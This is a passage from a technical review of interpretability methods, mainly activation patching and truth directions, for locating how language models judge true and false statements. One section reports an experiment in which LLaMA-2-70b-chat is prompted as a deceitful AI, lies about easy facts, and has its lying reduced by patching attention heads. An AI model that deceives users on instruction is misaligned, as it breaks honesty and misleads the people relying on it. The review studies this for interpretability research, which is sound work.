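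The check relies on contributions to the state that largely cancel when the statement is true. The first subject adds a prediction of its correct attribute and subtracts a marker for itself. The attribute subtracts itself and adds a marker for the subject it belongs to. These contributions largely cancel after "capital of France" and "Paris", but not after "capital of France" and "Rome", because the predicted and stated cities differ and the markers are for different countries. The state vector is therefore longer in the second case.

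A normalization step then divides the state by its length. The length is smaller after a true pair, so the division makes everything else in the state larger, including the prediction for the second attribute, and the model becomes more confident. Normalization also turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without this step, no linear boundary at the attribute could separate true from false sequences in their model.

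During training, the model first memorized which attribute belongs to which subject, and only later began to separate true from false sequences. This order makes sense because the model can't detect a wrong attribute before it has learned the right one.

The direction may emerge without falsehoods that cluster together in the training data. In the simplest version of the model, it emerged even when every training sequence was true. When the model could also learn where to attend, true sequences alone were not enough, because the model learned to ignore the first pair.

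This account fits two of the LLaMA-2 results. The comparison happens at the attribute, the counterpart of "Canada" in the Chicago statement, and the middle group of influential states begins there too. The account also suggests why true and false statements separate in Marks and Tegmark's pictures of the hidden states, even though they used no few-shot prompt to ask the model for a verdict.

The toy model can't show whether such a direction represents truth or likelihood, because in its training data the true attribute is the one that most often follows the subject. A direction formed like this would separate expected from unexpected words as well as true from false claims. That would help explain why the vector from the sweater report and similar passages changed so many verdicts on Spanish words.

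## What the examples, instructions and premises in the prompt contribute

In Marks and Tegmark's prompt, the Chicago statement follows two labelled examples. In other prompts it could follow an instruction or a set of premises. Their sweep can't measure what this surrounding text contributes, because the text is the same in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. To measure its contribution, researchers have to keep the statement fixed and change the text around it.

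Researchers could swap the labels in the examples, so that "Tokyo is in Japan" is FALSE and "Hanoi is in Poland" is TRUE. A model that follows this pattern should answer TRUE for the Chicago statement, even though the geography is the same.

### Wrong labels in the examples

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, swapped labels in this way on 14 text-classification datasets, including sentiment, hate speech and news topics. They gave models up to 40 labelled examples. In the main condition, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so in a sentiment task "positive" and "negative" were swapped throughout. They then measured how often the model labelled new texts correctly, after adjusting for any general bias towards one label.

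GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrongly labelled examples than with 40 correctly labelled ones. Random labels lowered its accuracy by 15 points. In tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the label that the swapped pattern predicted, so the wrong labels did more than confuse it.

Halawi and colleagues applied the model's output weights to the hidden state at the last position after each layer to see where the examples take effect, as Marks and Tegmark did at the final colon. Accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples in the early layers, then diverged quite abruptly, at layers 13 to 14 of 28 in GPT-J for almost every dataset and at layers 13 to 17 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B. After that, accuracy tended to keep rising with correct examples and to fall with wrong ones. With wrong examples, GPT-J's prediction after 16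 layers was more accurate than its final answer on all but one dataset.

The model's middle layers seem to favour a label for its ordinary meaning, before later layers apply the pattern in the examples. Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model instead learns new meanings for the labels from the examples, so that the words "positive" and "negative" no longer matter. They replaced the two words with "A" and "B" in a set of film reviews. The middle layers predicted the correct label better than chance with the original words, but not with the letters.

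The next table shows what happened to GPT-J's average accuracy when they set parts of the layers after layer 16 to zero.

| Part set to zero | Wrong examples | Correct examples | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% | 28.1 |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% | 27.9 |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% | 16.9 |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% | 16.3 |

Removing the late attention heads closes about 40% of the gap, while removing the late MLPs closes almost none of it. This makes sense because only attention can bring information from the examples to the last position. The remaining gap of 17 points must therefore come from attention in the first 16 layers, so the late layers cause less than half of the damage. The result does not hold in GPT-NeoX, a larger model, where removing the late heads slightly lowered accuracy with wrong examples.

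Halawi and colleagues then looked for heads that copy wrong labels. In a toy task where the examples label vegetables as "sport", such a head attends from "beet" to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and makes "sport" more likely. They picked the five GPT-J heads that did this most strongly in the toy task and set them to zero. This reduced the gap by an average of 38.9% across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads made little difference. When only half of the examples had wrong labels, removing the same five heads reduced the gap by 15%.

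Setting a head to zero can also disturb a model in ways unrelated to the head's function, as Halawi and colleagues acknowledge. Patching in the head's output from the run with correct examples would disturb the model less. But zeroing random heads had only a small effect, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the 38.9%.

### An instruction to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, used patching but varied an instruction instead of examples. They asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat, the conversational version of the largest LLaMA-2 model, whether easy statements were true. The prompt for the honest run opened with the model's standard instructions to be helpful and honest, while the prompt for the lying run described the model as a deceitful AI that always gives the wrong answer.

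The model answered 96.2% of a set of scientific facts correctly in the honest run and 4.4% in the lying run. Guessing would have got about half of them right, so the 4.4% score shows that the model still used information about which statements were true.

Campbell and colleagues copied the outputs of attention heads, rather than whole hidden states, from a run where the model was instructed to be honest into one where it was instructed to lie. They patched the last 25 positions in five consecutive layers at a time. Because the two instructions differ in length, they counted positions from the end of the prompt, where the text is the same. Patching layers 19 to 23 of 80 raised the lying run's accuracy from 2% to 63%.

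The patch raised accuracy from 2% to 63%, but a patch that left the model unable to tell true from false, or made it always give the same answer, would also have raised accuracy to about 50%. The 63% is only about 13 points above that level.

Campbell and colleagues left each of the 320 heads in these layers out of the patch in turn and measured the effect on 50 statements. Leaving a head out lowered accuracy in only 46 cases. Patching just those 46 heads raised accuracy on the scientific facts to 83%, a better result than patching all 320. Disruption alone can't explain accuracy that high. Some of the other heads may have pushed the model away from the honest answer.

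The 50 statements came from the scientific facts, so the other topics are a better test.

| Topic | Honest run | Lying run | Lying run with 46 heads patched | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 86% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 81% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 72% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 69% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 62% |
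| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 33% |

For inventions and chemical elements, the patched model was still wrong more often than right, so disruption remains a possible explanation. The statements about elements may have been hard to begin with, since accuracy on them was only 64.8% even in the honest run.

The wording of the instruction matters too. When the prompt told the model to answer "in a lying manner" and used a different opening for the reply, patching the same 46 heads brought accuracy to within 5 points of the honest run on all six topics. When the prompt told it to answer "in an inaccurate manner", patching them raised accuracy to only 44% on the scientific facts.

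Patching in the opposite direction, from the lying run to the honest one, lowered accuracy on the scientific facts from 96.2% to 19.5%. But when the lying run used an instruction to answer "in a deceptive manner", accuracy fell only to 71.1%, although patching honest states into that lying run had raised its accuracy from 8.2% to 88.7%. With this instruction, the measured importance of the same heads therefore depends on the direction of patching.

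### What patching 25 positions gains and loses

Campbell and colleagues also varied the number of positions. The table gives the accuracy on scientific facts after patching the 46 heads.

| Positions patched, counted from the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Last 1 | 8.8% |
| Last 5 | 35.2% |
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 15 | 70.4% |
| Last 20 | 81.1% |
| Last 25 | 83.0% |
| Last 30 | 83.0% |

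A sweep over single positions would probably have missed most of this effect. The instruction comes early in the prompt and can influence every later token, so if a researcher patches only the last position, later layers can still use information from the lying run at the other positions. Replacing many states at once prevents this.

However, the patch no longer shows which tokens matter. Campbell and colleagues began the model's reply with "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", which takes up about a dozen tokens. The last 25 positions therefore probably include this opening and much of a short statement. The patch could work by changing how the model processes the statement, how it prepares the reply, or both.

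In the table, accuracy rises sharply when the last five positions are patched and again when positions 11 to 15 from the end are added, but not when positions 6 to 10 are added. These increases depend on the order of patching, however. Positions 11 to 15 might matter only when the later positions also come from the honest run.

Patching more positions and layers also makes success less informative, because a patch that covers enough of the network reproduces the source run. This patch covered far less than that. It left in place everything that earlier layers had added in the lying run, and later heads could still attend to the instruction to lie, so the architecture did not guarantee the honest answers.

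Campbell and colleagues suggest that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses this estimate between about layers 19 and 23. Their evidence is that, up to about layer 23, some probes trained at the last position on the honest run were also about 90% accurate on the lying run. In later layers, accuracy fell as low as 10%, meaning that those probes labelled most true statements false and most false statements true.

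Another possible explanation for the reversal is that a probe trained at the last position of an honest run learns to detect the word the model is about to output. In the lying run the model outputs the opposite word, so the probe would fail even if a separate representation of truth had stayed the same. Campbell and colleagues leave open whether the reversed signal represents truth, an intention to lie or the answer word.

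Some instructions to give wrong answers did not work. When the prompt told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lies, it still gave the correct answer for 81% of the scientific facts. The model evidently could reverse its answers, but this wording rarely made it do so.

### Premises that change the right answer

Wrong labels and instructions to lie don't change whether a statement is true, but a premise can change what the model ought to conclude. For example, if the question is when New York has its shortest day, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere supports "December" and counts against "June".

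In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) used questions of this kind, ending each premise and each proposed answer with the word "correct" or "incorrect". They used truth directions, including the difference in means, as probes to estimate the probability the model assigned to each answer being true. The table gives average results for the difference in means at layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B.

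| Premises in the prompt | Answer that follows from the premises | Answer that conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Called correct | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The premises have a large effect, most of which disappears when the prompt labels them incorrect. Even then, the estimates lean slightly towards the premises' content, so the model seems to use that content to some extent regardless of the label.

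Some of the effect of adding premises has nothing to do with inference. Replacing the premises with unrelated ones changed the probe's output, in either direction, by about 60% as much as adding the real premises did. Premises made of random letters had a similar effect.

Schouten and colleagues then changed the hidden states without changing the text. They moved the states at the word "correct" after each premise, and at the full stop that follows it, towards the false side of the truth direction in layers 8 to 14. The estimated probability of answers that followed from the premises fell by at most about 10 percentage points, and that of conflicting answers rose.

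These opposite movements are the most useful part of the result because they show that the effect depended on how the answer was related to the premise. This is expected if the model uses the premise's position along this direction when it judges the answer. If attention had simply copied the added vector from the premise to the answer, both kinds of answer should have moved the same way. The effect is modest compared with the rise from 0.50 to 0.85 that the premises themselves produced.

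In the LLaMA-2 interventions, the directions from logistic regression might have had less effect only because the vectors were shorter. Schouten and colleagues gave all their vectors the same length, and the directions from logistic regression still had less effect than those from the difference in means. But they measured changes in a probe's output, so their experiment doesn't show how much the model's own verdict would have changed.

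Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the verdict itself in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their prompts state some facts and a logical formula, such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". The correct answer is True, but it becomes False if the prompt says that B is True. They ran a patching sweep between the two versions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and two Qwen3 models.

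In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, patching had the strongest effect at the changed truth value in the early layers, at the end of the formula in the middle layers (14 to 23), and at the end of the query in the late layers. These three groups closely resemble those in LLaMA-2. The middle effect is again the informative one, because the end of the formula is the first position where the model has both the facts and the complete formula, and later tokens seem to rely on what it computes there.

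Chen and colleagues repeated the sweep with the formula before the facts. In this order, the hidden states over the formula can't contain information about the facts, so patching them has no effect. The early and late effects remained, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the stages belong to the model and don't depend on the layout of the prompt. But the architecture makes those two effects likely anyway. The middle effect did depend on the layout, since the model could no longer combine facts and formula at the end of the formula. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also fell from 87% to 74%.

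In harder problems, patching the truth value in the facts still affected the answer when done in late layers. Across the models and prompt orders, the average correlation between the difficulty of a logical rule and this late effect was 0.45. The model seems to use the premises again when a problem is difficult, whereas in LLaMA-2 the state over the city name stopped affecting the answer once its information had moved to later tokens.

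These findings apply only to problems that a model solved in both versions. Qwen3-8B solved 75% of the problems in both versions, but Llama-3.1 solved only 38% and Mistral 35%, so the sweeps provide little evidence about how the weaker models normally handle such prompts.

### Asking for a rating instead of a label

The requested answer format can also affect a verdict. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, since 3 is the middle of the scale, but they would lead a user to different conclusions.

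A prompt can ask for a judgement as a rating from 1 to 5 or as a label such as Yes or No. Feldhus and colleagues wanted to know whether the model judges the content differently in the two formats or makes one judgement and expresses it differently. They studied five instruction-tuned models on tasks such as judging grammar, similarity and sentiment. For each task and format, they used gradients to estimate which connections between components would change the answer if patched.

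Of the 17 attention heads that mattered in Gemma-3-12B's grammar task, 3 mattered for both ratings and labels, 9 only for ratings and 5 only for labels. Feldhus and colleagues call the shared components a latent evaluator and propose that the others, mostly in the last layers, convert its judgement into the required format.

To test this, they copied the states of the shared components from a rating prompt with a positive judgement into a label prompt that the model would have answered negatively. The two prompts call for different words, so if the answer changes from "No" to "Yes", the patch can't have worked by copying a finished answer. The test is therefore more informative than patching at the final colon between two true-or-false prompts.

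In Qwen2.5-7B, the patch changed the answer in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. The other models rarely matched this. Of the 24 combinations of model and task, 6 had flip rates above 90% and 11 had flip rates below 10%. In Gemma-3-27B, the patch changed 96.8% of the similarity judgements and none of the grammar judgements.

Feldhus and colleagues argue that the shared judgement is present even where the patch fails, but that the last layers don't always use it in the form it has in a rating prompt. The patch would also fail if a model represented the judgement differently in each format. However, moving the shared components along a single direction changed the output in some cases where copying the components' full states did not, which supports the explanation Feldhus and colleagues give. The evidence for one common judgement is strong in Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker in the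 other models.

It is also uncertain whether models use the same components to judge factual statements. When Feldhus and colleagues set the shared components of Qwen2.5-7B to zero, its accuracy on CREAK, a test of factual claims, rose from 81.5% to 84%. Removing an equal number of random components lowered it to 48%. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the shared components lowered accuracy to 47.5%, about as much as removing random ones. So at least Qwen2.5-7B seems to use different components for checking facts than for judging grammar or similarity.

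The way a model begins its reply can distort the measurement of a true-or-false verdict. When Campbell and colleagues told LLaMA-2-70b-chat to lie and didn't write the start of its reply for it, the model often put a phrase such as "That's simple!" before "true" but gave "False" immediately. Comparing the probabilities of True and False for the next token therefore made the model look biased towards False, although part of the difference came only from how it started the reply, so the researchers supplied an opening.

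### Which parts of the verdict depend on the prompt

Premises, examples, instructions and the answer format can all change the verdict, but they seem to change different parts of the computation. Premises affect the model's judgement of a statement. Examples and instructions mainly affect which label it gives for that judgement, and the answer format affects how it expresses the label. The evidence for this division is that the middle layers still favour the correct label after wrong examples, and that some probes trained on an honest run still work on a lying run up to about layer 23.

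In LLaMA-2-7B, wrong examples take effect around the middle of the network, whereas the patch to counter an instruction to lie worked best about a quarter of the way up LLaMA-2-70b-chat. That is proportionally earlier than layer 15 of 40, where the states at the end of the statement stop affecting the verdict in LLaMA-2-13B. An instruction could therefore influence the model before it has finished computing whether the statement is true.

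This matters for interpreting the state over the full stop in the LLaMA-2 sweep. The examples there always pair true statements with TRUE, so copying the state from the Toronto run might transfer either the information that the statement is true or an early preference for the word TRUE. Copying the same state into a Chicago run whose examples have swapped labels would separate the two, provided the model followed the new pattern. The patch should push the verdict towards FALSE if the state represents truth. If it still pushed the verdict towards TRUE, the state would more likely represent a preference for that word.

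## Experiments on the reliability of patching

Running a patching experiment means choosing how to make the second prompt, how to measure the verdict and how many states to replace at once. If an equally reasonable choice moved the effect to another token or layer, the grid would partly reflect the method instead of the model. Zhang and Nanda repeated the same experiments with different choices to test whether this happens.

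### Adding noise or changing a word

For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, such as the cities where the Eiffel Tower and the Kinkakuji Temple are. They ran each pair in both directions in GPT-2 XL. The target prompt either named the other landmark or kept the original name with random noise added to the name's vectors, as in causal tracing. In both cases, they restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLPs at the name's last token.

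The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak almost disappeared with a replaced name. The peak was 2 to 5 times higher with noise across different numbers of restored layers.

However, noise doesn't always give the larger peak. When GPT-J had to add or subtract, replacing the numbers produced a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did, and for multiplication the two methods gave nearly equal peaks. So we can't correct a result from noise by dividing it by a constant.

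Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model because it was not trained on such inputs. Their evidence comes from the task about Mary, John and the drink, in which GPT-2 small must name the recipient. Some attention heads attend to the recipient's name and copy it. On ordinary prompts, these heads placed 0.58 of their attention on that name. After a swap of names, they attended to the other name in much the same way. With noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that normally determine where these heads attend recovered the full logit difference after a swap (a normalized effect of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

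The Chicago and Toronto sweep replaces one city's name with the other's, so both prompts are ordinary text. Adding noise to the name would work badly, because a scrambled name wouldn't identify a city and the statement would be neither true nor false. But the sweep detects only what differs between the two prompts. If a state records that the subject is a large North American city, patching it would show no effect, even if the verdict depended on that information.

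The results also depend on which word is changed. In the task about Mary and John, Zhang and Nanda found at most one of the three main heads that copy the recipient's name when they changed the second mention of John. When they instead changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they found all three heads with five of the six combinations of corruption method and metric. A sweep that changes the country instead of the city might likewise show different hidden states.

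### Measuring probability or log probability

Zhang and Nanda also measured the same patches in two ways. They added up the effects at the subject's last token and compared that total with the total for the subject's middle tokens.

| Second prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When a name is replaced, the last token seems more than four times as important as the middle tokens by probability, but only slightly more important by logit difference. With noise, even the order of importance changes.

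Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that push against the right answer. In GPT-2 small, two heads make the recipient's name less likely. After the swap, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which meant −0.027 or lower. One head had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead.

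In a true-or-false sweep, probability would hide patches that make the model even more confident in FALSE, just as it can hide other large shifts in the preprint's grids. The log-probability difference D would show these patches.

D can also be misleading, because a patch could move D towards TRUE while making some third word the most likely continuation. The grid would then look like progress towards a true verdict. Recording the total probability of the two labels alongside D helps to detect this.

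### One layer or several

Causal tracing often restores several neighbouring layers at once. To see what this adds, Zhang and Nanda restored GPT-2 XL's MLP outputs one layer at a time and summed the effects of neighbouring layers. They then compared this sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. The peak of the joint effect was 1.40 times the peak of the sum for windows of 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak.

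The layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, or patching the whole window may keep out information from the target prompt that would otherwise return between patches. Either way, the result should be attributed to the window as a whole. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

This applies only partly to the true-or-false sweep. Zhang and Nanda replaced what one MLP adds, m(i, l), while the sweep replaces the running total h(i, l), which already includes what earlier layers added. The sweep therefore doesn't need a window to capture their combined effect.

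Patching a window of layers would still change what happens after the patch, because it would prevent the next few layers from adding information about Chicago to the full stop again. The effect there would probably appear to start earlier, at a layer that depends on the width of the window. The layer numbers from the LLaMA-2 sweep therefore cannot be compared directly with those from the experiment on lying, which patched five layers at a time.

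### Several routes to the same fact

A patch can also have a small effect because the model has another way to produce the answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such alternatives in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

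They first looked for the layer at which the model has finished processing the name. They copied the name's state after one layer into all later layers, so that those layers could add nothing to it. They took the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German" as the end of the necessary processing. On average, this was layer 4.6 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen.

Next, they passed the name through only some of the layers up to that point. The skipped layers received states from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is English. At each step, the search skipped as many layers as it could while keeping the answer "German". The resulting path skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of cases for LLaMA and 78.6% for Qwen.

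Finally, they allowed the search to use later layers too. It found a different path that also worked for 80.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much later, on average at layer 13.9 in LLaMA and 18.1 in Qwen.

If a researcher disables a layer and the model's answer doesn't change, that layer may still produce the answer in an ordinary run, because the model may have reached it by an alternative path when the layer was disabled. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model ever uses these alternative paths without an intervention. Their search was not exhaustive, so there may be more paths than they found.

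To check whether the Bill Gates states had influenced the results, the researchers gave the skipped layers the most recent state from the path instead. The number of layers in a path hardly changed, but LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 on average rather than 13.9. The amount of processing therefore seems to be a stable finding, but where it happens depends on the method.

Hochman and colleagues also ran a set of tests closer to the true-or-false sweep. They took the finished state of the name from the end of the path they had found first and changed the states around it.

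| Change to the name's states | Wrong answers, LLaMA | Wrong answers, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the path, then switch to Bill Gates | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Use Bill Gates first, then insert the finished state into all later layers | 44.5% | 56.05% |
| Insert the finished state into every layer | 37.0% | 62.65% |

The finished state is almost always necessary to produce the answer, but it often isn't sufficient. One reason is that later tokens also take information from the name's states at earlier layers. In LLaMA, about half of the paths included at least one layer that had to pass information on to later tokens. In the last row, removing Bill Gates from the early layers isn't enough either, though this may be partly because a finished state is an unusual input for an early layer.

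In the true-or-false sweep, patching the full stop at a late layer likewise misses any information that has already passed to later tokens, while patching it at an early layer may insert an incomplete state. If the model passes on some of the information before the state is complete and the rest afterwards, no single patch can transfer all of it. The grid would then show several weak effects at the full stop, even though that position matters a lot.

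### Layers that compensate for a change

Later layers can also reduce an intervention's effect. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Late MLPs also lowered the score of the most likely token. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training and would therefore encourage backups to develop.

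*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. The experiments replaced a head's output with its output from unrelated text, then compared how much the head had directly added to the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

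This compensation occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and very uneven. The same head might have almost no compensation on one token and too much on another, so that the correct token became more likely after the intervention. For some heads, the direct contribution had no clear relation to the fall in the logit. This is another reason not to rely on a single pair of prompts.

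Part of the compensation comes from MLPs that normally cancel some of a head's output. When the output is missing, they have less to cancel. Another part, possibly 30%, comes from the final normalization. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the hidden state, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and leaves everything else larger. With S for the divisor before the intervention and S′ for the one after it, the change in the logit when no other component reacts is

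change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, because the normalization adds 0.2 to the original logit and increases the amount subtracted from 0.5 to 0.51.

The log-probability difference, D, largely avoids this last problem. Normalization in the LLaMA models multiplies both labels' logits by the same factor, which changes the size of D but not its sign, so rescaling alone cannot flip a verdict. For example, if D is −3, a factor of 1.02 moves it only to −3.06.

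D does not correct for the other kinds of compensation. After a patch over the full stop, some heads may rely more than usual on the unchanged states over "Chicago" and "Canada". The measured effect is net of any such compensation, so it could understate how much the full stop normally contributes to the verdict.

Neighbouring layers also partly cancel each other when nobody has intervened. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of the seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, the second layer's contribution pointed partly against the first's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means exactly opposite. If the two contributions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. The pattern did not appear between layers further apart,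 or in GPT-2.

The cancellation is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and occurs most often at tokens such as punctuation, numbers and dates, so it probably occurs at the full stop of a true-or-false statement. Patrawala and colleagues also found that a layer cancels more when the layer before it contributes more. A layer may likewise cancel a vector that a researcher adds after the previous layer, which they think helps explain why moving states along a direction often requires a very large vector. Replacing a whole hidden state should be less affected, because the next layer receives a state that it would also have received in the source run.

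### Combinations that never occur naturally

In a patched run, the hidden state over the city represents "Chicago", while the state over the full stop comes from a sentence about Toronto. Each state could occur on real text, but no text would produce both together. The words after the full stop therefore receive contradictory information, and the model may respond in a way it never does on real text.

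Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric version of the problem. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that if the natural states form a convex region, some such combination falls outside it unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

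Grant and colleagues also measured three interventions that change part of a vector in real models: adding a difference in means, DAS, and rebuilding a state from a limited set of learned features. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other. They did not test swaps of whole states at one position. Their geometric argument still applies to these swaps if we join the states at all positions into one long vector, because the patch then replaces only some of that vector's numbers.

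An unnatural state can be harmless if the change lies in a direction that later layers ignore, since the output stays the same. In other cases, the output changes for the wrong reason, as in a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed. The network has three units, each of which is either inactive or adds to a score, and it assigns an input to class A if the score is above zero. Grant and colleagues took the difference between the average states of classes A and B and added it to both states in class B.

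| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first case, with the difference added | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second case, with the difference added | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changed states count as class A, so the intervention looks successful. In the first case, however, it activates unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. In the second, it activates unit 1, as a natural member of A might. The difference in means is fairly safe from the misleading directions that DAS can find, but using it can still activate a pathway that the network never normally uses. The example is somewhat contrived, since even the average of the two A states gets a score of 0, but it shows that we can't tell from the output which pathway the network used.

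An extended version of the network classifies the first changed state as A in some contexts but as a third class in others, where it would not classify a natural state that way. A patch can therefore pass every test on one prompt and behave differently on another. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves states from natural ones, and repeating the intervention in different contexts. For a true-or-false sweep, repeating it could mean trying several sets of labelled examples before the same Chicago statement.

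### Finding a location and editing there

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit a fact in a model's weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the natural assumption that edits work best where tracing finds the strongest effect. They used 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. For example, they tried to change the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden.

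For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit to the MLP at that layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

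The edits worked so well that there was little variation in success to predict. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at the other layers tested, apart from the last. But Hase and colleagues also found no relation between tracing results and edit success when they used other measures of success, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer even with noise on the subject, the last of which closely resembles causal tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

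Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works wherever it changes a step the model needs, even if the fact isn't stored there. Under either explanation, tracing can still be right about where information passes through the prompt, because that is a different question from where to change the weights.

For truth judgements, this means that a strong patching effect over the full stop isn't a reason to expect that editing the weights at those layers will work best. Marks and Tegmark changed hidden states instead of weights, which is closer to patching, but the large effects they got at the states their patching sweep had picked don't show that other states would have worked less well. To find out, a researcher would have to apply the same shift at many positions and layers and check, for each statement,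 whether the shift has larger effects where patching did.

Averages can hide large differences between statements, so the comparison has to be made for each statement individually. In GPT-J, editing methods usually target layers 4 to 9, but for many of the 652 facts the tracing effect was strongest in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

### Controls for a true-or-false sweep

A more reliable version of the LLaMA-2 sweep would use a few hundred pairs of statements about many countries, and only pairs that the model judges correctly before any patch. It would patch every pair in both directions, because the results might differ. The model might answer FALSE if it detects even one sign of a mismatch. One hidden state from the Chicago prompt could then be enough to change the verdict on the Toronto statement to FALSE, while no single state from the Toronto prompt could change the verdict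 on the Chicago statement to TRUE.

It would also use sources unrelated to the target. If the full stop's state holds a truth value, we would expect the following results for the Chicago prompt.

| Source of the full stop's state | Expected effect on D |
|---|---|
| "The city of Toronto is in Canada." | Rises |
| "The city of Lyon is in France." | Rises |
| "The city of Boston is in Canada." | Little change |
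| "Please close the door." | No consistent push towards TRUE |

If the Boston state raised D as much as the Toronto state, the effect would probably come from disturbing the model. If the Toronto state raised D and the Lyon state didn't, the full stop would more likely hold something specific to Canada than a general truth value. Replacing the full stop's state with its own state from the same prompt should change nothing, so this is an easy way to catch errors in the code.

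For each position and layer, the researcher should report the average change in D, its spread across pairs and the share of verdicts that flipped. An average rise of 2 could mean that D rose by about 2 for every pair, or that it rose by 10 for a fifth of them and stayed the same for the rest. Pairs that share a city or a statement are not independent, so the researcher should calculate the uncertainty over groups of related pairs. The largest of several hundred effects is likely to be partly due to chance, so it is better to choose the important positions and layers on one half of the pairs and measure their effects on the other half.

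## What a flipped answer does and does not prove

If a patch makes the model answer TRUE to the Chicago statement, the inserted state was sufficient to produce the source's answer in the target prompt, though not necessarily in others. *PatchLens* interprets the result this way, as is usual, and adds that an unchanged answer would have meant the relevant information was "encoded elsewhere". The second claim doesn't follow, as a very small circuit shows.

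### Two routes to the same verdict

In a hypothetical model, information about the statement reaches the final colon by two routes, one through the full stop and one directly from the words. Each route carries a signal that is on in the Toronto prompt and off in the Chicago prompt. One version of the model answers TRUE if either signal is on, and another only if both are.

| Run | Full-stop signal | Word signal | Answer if either is enough | Answer if both are required |
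|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, unmodified | Off | Off | FALSE | FALSE |
| Chicago, with the full stop from Toronto | On | Off | TRUE | FALSE |
| Toronto, with the full stop from Chicago | Off | On | TRUE | FALSE |
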